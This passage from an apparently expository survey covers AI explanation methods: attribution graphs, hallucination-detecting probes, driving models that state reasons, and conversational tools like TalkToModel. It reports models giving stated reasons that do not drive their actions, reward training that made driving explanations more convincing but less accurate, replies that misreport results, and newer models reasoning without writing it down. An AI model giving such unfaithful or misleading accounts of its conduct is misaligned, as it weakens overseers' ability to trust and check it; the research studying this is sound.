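In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on an internal step representing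 the state, which deleting words from the prompt could not have shown.

The tests are coarser than the graphs, though, because researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and report the layer at which the change has the most effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same changes in the substitute and in the original, the results were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

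Researchers can also use these interventions to answer follow-up questions. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt does not name, and weaker ones for disorders of the bile system. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of bile disorders. A doctor who asked why the model suggested visual disturbances rather than decreased appetite would get an answer backed by an experiment, but only if an analyst was available to run it.

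### How long a graph takes to read

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph also explains only one token, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens could need a hundred graphs.

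The researchers roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples all come from these successes. Even an auditor who could wait overnight would therefore have no good explanation for most prompts, and analysts cannot handle prompts of thousands of words.

Many of the failures have known causes. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Haiku had to pick the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, the graph showed a feature marking option B as correct, but not how the model had recognized 1945, which is what a user would want to know. In another case, where someone had disguised a request for malware by scrambling the text, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why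 the model refused.

### Open tools and newer methods

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that applies the method to models whose parameters are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library calculates a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features and watch the output. It requires transcoders already trained for the model. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the display, has also published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations. An outside analyst can now produce a graph but still has to interpret it.

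Some later work tries to reduce the number of features researchers have to read. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax and other details of little interest. Researchers averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model had wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking a particular turn out of a set of ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because averaging loses specific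 words.

The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a faster method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to identify the concepts a model represents at a middle layer. An improved version, the J++ lens, more reliably finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, such as Texas in the Dallas example. A list of concepts doesn't show how they combined to produce the answer, and it gives less detail than the full sentences that some other tools generate from activations.

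Other researchers question whether the trained features are needed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. If this holds, analysts could work with a model's own neurons instead of trained features, which are an imperfect substitute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the estimate an important update but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

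Features from sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, they generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

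Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be to understand fully how models work by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text may miss problems. Lindsey wants better tools for monitoring activations directly, as well as investigations into why models misbehaved. An investigation after an incident can take days, but monitoring a model while it runs requires a method much faster than building a graph.

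### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Training the probe on labelled examples leaves the language model unchanged.

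In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes to flag hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a checker cannot judge a whole claim until the sentence is finished. In their example, yellow highlighting on a legal text gets stronger as the probe's score rises.

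The probe adds negligible computation, as Obeso and colleagues say. An activation of Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of their two main models, has 8,192 numbers, so the probe adds 8,192 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 70 billion. The probe can score a token only when the model reads it back in to choose the next one, so a flag appears one token late. Fact-checking the same text against outside sources can mean checking dozens of claims for one sentence, with several web searches for each.

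### Where the labels come from

To train the probes, Obeso and colleagues needed long texts in which every invented entity was marked. They had language models answer thousands of questions about people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers treated entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail could count as invented.

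The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person looked up 50 entities and agreed with 84% of their labels. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. The probes learn from these labels, and most of their test scores depend on labels of the same kind, so those scores measure agreement with an imperfect labeling procedure.

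Often only a few characters of an entity are false. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. Training therefore relies increasingly on the highest-scoring token in each entity. At least one token has to score high if the entity is invented, and all of them have to score low if it is real.

### How accurate the flags are

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first three columns of figures show AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the share of hallucinations that the two probes catch when set to wrongly flag 10% of correct items. The version with adapters adds small trained components to the language model itself.

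| Text | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Caught (linear / adapters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% / 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% / 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% / 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% / 65% |

The uncertainty measures estimate how unsure the model is, for example by sampling several answers and comparing their meanings. Both probes outperformed these measures on every kind of text.

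Neither the medical questions nor the mathematics problems were in the training data. The probe performed as well on medical answers as on factual ones, which is encouraging for use in new fields. For mathematics, the probe's highest token score was used to judge the whole answer, so a user would learn that a solution is probably wrong but not necessarily where the error is. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts.

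Suppose a long answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. The probe with adapters would flag about 14 of the 20 invented entities, but also about 8 of the 80 correct ones. More than a third of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss about six of the invented entities.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe's flags to interrupt the model. On short factual questions, they stopped its answer and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as a token's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for real products.

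Another difficulty is that the adapters change the model the probe is supposed to monitor. An extra penalty during training keeps the change small. With it, the probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUC of 0.89, and the model's answers were about as good as before. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaces the weighted sum with a small nonlinear network and reports better detection than linear probes, also in real time.

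### What a flag leaves out

A flag marks a name or date as probably invented but does not show what is wrong with it or why the model wrote it. An error can also go unflagged if the entities are real and only the relation between them is false, as when a model credits a real paper to the wrong author.

Lindsey and colleagues traced an error of this kind. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model declined to answer because nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them, even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers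 strongly suppressed the familiarity features, the model eventually declined to answer about Karpathy too.

This reason would be useful to someone reading the answer, because it suggests that other citations for well-known researchers need checking even when they look convincing, and that an admission of ignorance about an obscure researcher is less of a concern. But the researchers studying the model had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find it. Attribution graphs show only active features, and the important fact here was that the "can't answer" features were inactive.

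A probe's score does not identify this mechanism or any other. Probes trained on one model also detected hallucinations in texts by other models, typically with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's texts. In that test, the probe reads only the activations of a model that did not write the text, so its score cannot depend on what happened inside the model that did. A flag may therefore mean that the model reading the text represents a statement as doubtful. Such a flag can be a useful warning, but users should not take it as evidence of how the statement was produced.

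The user also cannot use the probe to answer follow-up questions. It detects only the property it was trained on, so finding out whether the date or the name is wrong would require new labels and a new probe.

Obeso and colleagues report no test with users. Readers might check the flagged names and catch errors they would otherwise miss, but they might also stop checking anything that isn't flagged. In the example with 100 entities, they would then accept all six invented entities that weren't flagged.

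## Driving systems that state their reasons

Driving leaves the least time for an explanation. Someone in an automated car has only as long as the traffic allows, while a reader who sees a flagged name can stop and look it up. Several recent driving models write a short reason before they plan a path, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side." The text is ready almost at once and anyone can understand it, but it explains the manoeuvre only if the path depends on the stated reason.

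### From camera images to a reason and a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. In the main experiments, it receives a record of the car's recent motion, two seconds of video from two front cameras, and sometimes a route. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A language model called Cosmos-Reason reads these tokens and writes the reason for the driving decision. A second network, the action decoder, then plans about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second. Software converts these numbers into positions on the road.

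The decoder starts from random numbers and corrects them in a few steps:

new a = a + δ × v(a, o, r)

Here a is the current version of the plan, δ is the step size, o is the camera and motion data, r is the written reason, and v is the correction that the decoder predicts. Suppose one acceleration starts at a random value of 1 and the right value is −2. An ideal decoder predicts a correction of −3 at each step, so five steps of size 0.2 give 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and −2. The decoder receives both o and r, but nothing in this design forces it to use the reason, because it can also predict the correction from the camera and motion data.

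The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. Human annotators first watched two seconds of driving and marked whatever might influence the driver, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to the marked causes. Language models labelled most of the data in a similar way. This procedure keeps later events out of the stated causes, but the sentences are an observer's account of someone else's driving. A model trained on them learns to give reasons that an observer would find sensible, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

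The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, just under the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for automated driving. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels less than three metres in that time. Writing a 40-token reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. If the model also wrote out its path token by token, the total would rise to 312 milliseconds.

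In newer versions, the largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is a teacher for smaller models that run in the car, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces one of these smaller models, Alpamayo 2 Edge. An AI-generated summary at the top of the post gives its latency on NVIDIA's in-car computer as 160 to 190 milliseconds. To save computation, the model writes a reason only "when needed", so there may be no explanation for much of the driving it treats as routine, even when that driving surprises a passenger.

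### Why agreement is not enough

NVIDIA tested whether Alpamayo-R1's stated reason matches its planned path. A program converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behavior described in the reason. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either differs or the program cannot interpret the reason.

After learning from the labelled examples, a small version of the model scored 0.62 on average for agreement between its reasons and its path. NVIDIA then trained it further with rewards for better reasons, which another AI model judged by comparing them with the reference reasons. The quality of the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the path fell to 0.53. The reasons had become more convincing and described less accurately what the car was about to do. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement with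 the path, the agreement score rose to 0.85, and the paths came closer to those of human drivers.

Testing whether the stated reason agrees with the planned path is useful, because a reason that contradicts the path is a bad explanation. But agreement does not show that the reason influenced the path. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, and the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and plans to brake. The image of the pedestrian could have caused both the sentence and the braking, without the sentence affecting the braking. The reward for agreement does not rule this out, because the model can also earn it by learning to write sentences that fit the path it would have planned anyway.

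*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a faithful model as a chain in which the image determines a description of the scene, the description determines a justification, the justification determines a decision, and the decision determines the path. Every link has to be consistent, but a model can produce consistent text at every stage and still compute its path in some other way. The decisive test is to overwrite the decision. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the path has to turn right, and the model must not be able to recover the original plan from the image.

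Better driving also doesn't show that a network uses the reasons it states. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the drivable area in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained without reasons. Learning to write reasons may have taught the network to notice more of the scene, whether or not it uses the sentence it writes. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, where one version had further training by trial and reward. That training often improved the path even when an annotator judged the reason unchanged or worse.

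They also trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check each link of the chain, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes. This suggests that training for consistency has practical benefits. Consistency is necessary for the text to have produced the action, but it doesn't prove that it did.

### Changing the reason and watching the path

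Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the overwriting test on four driving models. They kept the camera images fixed, replaced the model's reason and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any change of wording might disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

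effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, blanking moved the path by 3.28 metres on average. Rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", moved it by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, or 19% of the camera effect. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.

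| Model | Reason deleted | Replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION react more when the text is removed than when its meaning changes. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds to all three changes of meaning. It has the same design as the Alpamayo-R1 tested here but received additional training with rewards. Training may therefore strengthen the link, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

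A car can drive safely even when editing its stated reason has little effect on what it does. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone changes the reason to "the path is clear", a safe car should brake anyway. A planner that followed every edited sentence would be dangerous, although its explanations would be faithful. But when the planner departs from the sentence, it is using information that the sentence leaves out, so a passenger who reads the sentence gets only part of the explanation.

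Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons match the direction of the path. AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. A car that moves slightly to the right around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane six seconds later. AutoVLA's words usually match its path, but the table shows that changing their meaning has little effect on it, so the match does not show that the words cause the path.

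In another test, the researchers used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so they respond to what the cameras show. However, the path did not always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, its stated plan changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed almost the same.

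### What the path depends on instead

A driving model that writes out its reasoning may plan its path from the car's own recent motion. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 examples and withheld different kinds of information. A model that received everything and wrote out its reasoning scored 92.56 for its planned path, while a model without camera images or written reasoning scored 92.92. When they instead withheld the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal, the reasoning model's score fell to 54.56. Continuing the present movement was apparently enough to score well in most scenes over the three seconds of the test.

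Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the written reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, and the score hardly changed, at 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model's written reasoning still fit the images, but its planned path went in the opposite direction. For example, the reasoning supported a left turn while the path went right, an error that someone reading only the text would have missed.

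Experiments with robot arms fit the idea that a model uses its written reasoning mainly when the text contains information the other inputs lack. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found that false reasoning did most damage in tasks where only language, and not the scene, determines the goal. When the researchers corrupted the instruction but supplied correct reasoning, the robot's success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) studied the same robot model and found that edits to its reasoning changed its movements, but not reliably in the intended direction, and had no significant effect on success. A car's cameras and motion record already contain most of the information needed for the next few seconds of driving.

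### Asking the model a question

A passenger might also want to ask whether the car would still have pulled out if the light had been red. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions of this kind. Some concerned objects that affected the car, and others concerned objects that were visible but did not affect it, such as a parked van. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. A general-purpose model from the Cosmos-Reason family, on which Alpamayo-1.5 builds, got the highest score, 70.6%. Chembu and colleagues attribute such losses in accuracy to how driving models are trained, particularly to rewards that tie their reasoning to familiar driving paths.

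The passenger wants to know what this car would do, so a correct answer would not be enough. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1). When the researchers asked models to plan for a changed scene, many overreacted or kept nearly the same path. A model can therefore say it would have stopped at a red light and still plan to drive on. To find out what it would do, someone has to change the scene and run the model again, as Manalu and colleagues did.

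### The person in the car

Even a perfectly faithful reason would be hard to use while driving. At the reading speed mentioned earlier, about six tokens a second, a passenger would need nearly seven seconds to read a 40-token reason. Alpamayo-R1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so the planned path would end before the passenger finished reading.

Much shorter messages can help if they come early. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues tested 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Before the car braked, some heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. People who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and they drove better with it. Those who heard both messages drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

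Du and colleagues studied the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019). Their 32 participants each rode in a simulated automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the manoeuvre, one after it, and one that let the driver approve or reject the manoeuvre. Participants trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it gave explanations beforehand. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ between conditions.

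These results offer limited reassurance about a car that states its own reasons. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the messages, so the drivers were not relying on a model to give its real reasons. Higher trust is an advantage only if the car is trustworthy, and Du and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether people noticed a wrong manoeuvre and took over in time. A message such as "Obstacle ahead" is useful mainly as a warning about the road. The driver can check that warning by looking up, but can't check a claim about how the model chose its path that way.

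Research on AI advice in other tasks suggests that people are more likely to defer to the AI when they have little time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which in this case came from an AI. Giving people more time weakened it. A second experiment gave people extra time only when the AI's confidence was low, and added an explanation. People then did better when the AI was wrong. However, they had time to think about the explanation, which a driver in the middle of a swerve does not.

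In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with AI assistance. Time pressure changed which forms of assistance worked best, and people who tended to overrely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who did not. A format that helps people when they have plenty of time may therefore not help when they are rushed. Neither experiment took place in a car, so they don't show directly what a driver would do, but they give little reason to expect a driver to weigh a written argument within a second or two. An early warning that the system is unsure, with enough time to take over, seems more promising than a fuller reason for a manoeuvre already under way.

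### Explanations after the event

The written reasons may be meant for engineers and investigators, who can read them later. According to The Next Web, the commercial hope behind Alpamayo is that a car that can justify a swerve will be easier to certify, audit and defend. NVIDIA also has a model called AlpaJudge that scores the reasons, and developers use the scores to choose training examples and as rewards in further training.

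After a drive, an investigator has time for checks that a passenger could never make during it. The investigator can spend hours on one manoeuvre, compare the stated reason with the video and notice that the reason omits a cyclist. The omission is a useful clue, but it doesn't prove that the model missed the cyclist, because the path may depend on things the text leaves out. The investigator can then erase the cyclist from the images, or alter the stated reason, and see whether the path changes.

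But waiting does not make the original sentence more faithful. In the mirrored-motion test by Song and colleagues, a log of the written reasons would have contained sound arguments for turning one way beside paths that turned the other way. An investigator who trusted the text might look for a fault in the steering, when the problem was the model's dependence on past movement. Investigators also could not run the necessary experiments from the reasons alone. To repeat the decision, they need the camera images, the motion record, the exact model version and the random numbers from which the decoder started.

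## TalkToModel and later systems that answer questions about a prediction

A conversational explanation system lets a user ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language and answers by running explanation methods. For models that use tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications, some of these systems can test what influenced a prediction, much as editing images tests what influenced a driving model.

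Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, of whom 24 wanted explanations without having to learn commands and 17 wanted the system to choose which method to run. Only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, one of the most common methods, and none understood how any other method worked.

### From a question to an answer

In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) give an example from a system that explains forecasts of an office building's electricity use. A user asks to see the data, then record 38, and next asks, "What is the prediction and how to change it?"

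The system first parses the question into commands that a program can run. This question has two parts, and running the model answers the first. The second, "how to change it", requires a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would change the output. The question doesn't include a record number, so the system has to take 38 from the earlier turn. It produces two commands, predict_one(id=38) and cfes_one(id=38). A program runs them, the system displays the results, and the exchange becomes part of the context for the next question.

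The system chooses a method based on the question. If the user asks why the forecast is so high, the system computes feature scores such as Shapley values. If the user asks what would happen if the room were five degrees warmer, the system changes the temperature in the record and runs the model again. This second answer is the model's own output, so it is exact if the system changed the right number in the right record. Feature scores are usually approximations, so the system can give a poor explanation even when it picks the right method.

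### How TalkToModel works

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system that most later researchers compare their work with. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

TalkToModel has a grammar, a small set of commands with rules for combining them. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Other commands change a value, count the model's errors or look for counterfactual explanations. Slack and colleagues found that the grammar could express 30 of 31 typical questions about AI systems, which other researchers had collected in interviews with designers.

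The language model T5 translates questions into commands in this grammar. To train it, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with gaps for feature names and values, and a program filled the gaps to produce 20,000 to 40,000 question-command pairs for each dataset. During translation, software blocks every token that the grammar does not allow next, so the result is always a valid command, though not always the one the user meant.

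Follow-up questions often omit details given earlier in the conversation. A user who has asked about people over 30 might then ask, "what if they were twenty years older?" TalkToModel's grammar has one command for the last filter and another for the last operation, and a program searches the conversation to find what each refers to.

When a user asks why the model made a prediction, TalkToModel computes five explanations and shows the one that does best in a test of faithfulness. One comes from KernelSHAP and four come from LIME with different settings. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for slightly altered versions of the input. The test adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output moves:

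score = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(K)

Here D(k) is the average change in the output when noise is added to the top k features, and K is half the number of features. Suppose there are eight features, and adding noise to the top one, two, three and four features changes the predicted probability by an average of 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. These add up to a score of 0.32. A second explanation ranks the same four features in a different order, and the changes are 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10. Its score is 0.24, so the user sees the first explanation.

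The chosen explanation can still be poor, because the test only compares the five candidates with one another. Slack and colleagues report that their selected explanations scored best on nearly all of a separate set of faithfulness measures. But those measures also depend on how the output changes when features are altered, so they favour a method that selects explanations in much the same way.

TalkToModel typically replies in under two seconds. The model in its user study was a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and needs little computation. TalkToModel compares candidate explanations using a test in which each average requires 10,000 noisy copies of the input. With eight features and five candidates, the comparison can require 200,000 model evaluations, which would take more than half an hour if run one after another at 10 milliseconds each. A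 system for deep networks would need to run many evaluations in parallel or use a test that needs less computation.

Finally, TalkToModel inserts the results into prewritten sentences. These repeat what the system did, with phrases such as "data with age greater than 30", so the user has a chance to notice a misunderstanding.

### How well TalkToModel did

Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and had crowd workers reword them. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the questions about diabetes, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 63.5% of those about credit. On questions that required combinations of commands absent from the training data, its accuracy was 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%, respectively.

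The user study had 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. They answered five questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar questions with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source tool that shows explanations in tabs and charts. For example, they had to determine whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction, and how many people the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes.

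Most of the healthcare workers (73%) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Among the 13 professionals, 85% found TalkToModel easier, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use it. One professional explained that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

The participants' answers are stronger evidence than their preferences. Healthcare workers could mark a question as impossible to determine, and they did so less often with TalkToModel than with the dashboard. If those questions count as unanswered, they got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The professionals correctly answered every question they attempted with TalkToModel and 62.5% of those they attempted with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with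 the dashboard.

Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, users had to find the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features themselves, whereas TalkToModel did these steps for them. The study shows that people can get information out of a model faster and more reliably by asking for it. It did not test whether they could tell a good prediction from a bad one.

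### Replacing the grammar with a larger language model

Most newer systems give a general-purpose language model a list of functions with descriptions and let it write the calls. Developers then don't have to build a grammar and train a translator for every dataset. Krjutškov and colleagues tested four models on questions about a building's electricity use, and the best wrote exactly the right calls for 93–94% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with TalkToModel's because the questions were different.

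*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for explaining language models in which a single model performs the task, interprets the user's questions and helps to explain its own answers. Parsing accuracy reached 88% with a 70-billion-parameter model that first chose the type of operation and then filled in the details. The system can compute feature attributions and can also prompt the model to justify its answer in words. Like the travel assistant's reason, such a justification may not be faithful. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with users.

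*CoXQL* (2024) is a set of questions paired with their correct commands, which developers can use to compare ways of parsing questions. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface that passes questions about a language model to specialized interpretability tools and summarizes their results.

*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how TalkToModel can mislead a user by misreading a follow-up question. A user asked about a patient, "What if the glucose was 50?" TalkToModel replied that the patient was still likely not to have diabetes. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105 and replied that the patient was likely to have diabetes. With glucose at 105, the model still predicted no diabetes. The reply did mention the body mass index, but a user reading quickly could easily conclude that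 a small rise in glucose changes the prediction.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's language components with an 8-billion-parameter model and left the explanation methods unchanged. They had 30 people without special expertise use both versions. Participants answered 92% of questions correctly with the new version and 59% with the original, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable.

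The original TalkToModel did much worse here than in the study by Slack and colleagues, where healthcare workers got 92% of their completed questions right. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included questions that required follow-ups. Its results therefore depend heavily on what people ask, and a high score on separate questions is weak evidence of how well it handles a conversation.

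In SimXAI, the language model also reads the results and writes the reply. The results fully supported its replies in 91.5% to 93.6% of test cases, so about one in 14 replies added to the results or changed them. TalkToModel's prewritten sentences avoid this problem but make its answers stiffer.

### Why the Explainability Assistant hides its results

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) adapts the system from the electricity example to heart disease. The adapted system explains a model that uses 13 measurements, such as age and resting blood pressure, to predict whether a patient has coronary artery disease. The language model can choose from 20 functions, including Shapley scores, counterfactual explanations and what-if tests.

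For each question, the language model writes a list of function calls and a short description of what it is about to do. The hospital's server runs the functions and displays the results in prewritten templates. The language model never receives these results, even in later turns.

The language model is not shown the results, mainly to protect privacy. An outside company may run the language model, and results can contain patient records or allow someone to reconstruct them. This rule protects only the data that the functions use, so details that a doctor types into a question still go to the company. The rule also prevents the language model from misreporting a result. The user sees the function calls beside the results and can check whether the system understood the question.

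The tradeoff is that the system cannot answer some follow-up questions. The language model has access to the earlier questions and function calls but not the table of scores. If the table lists resting blood pressure first and the doctor asks what would happen if "the top one" were lower, the model cannot tell which feature the doctor means. It also cannot pick out the one number that answers a question. A participant in the user study noticed that the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the most important factor.

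### Testing 343 turns

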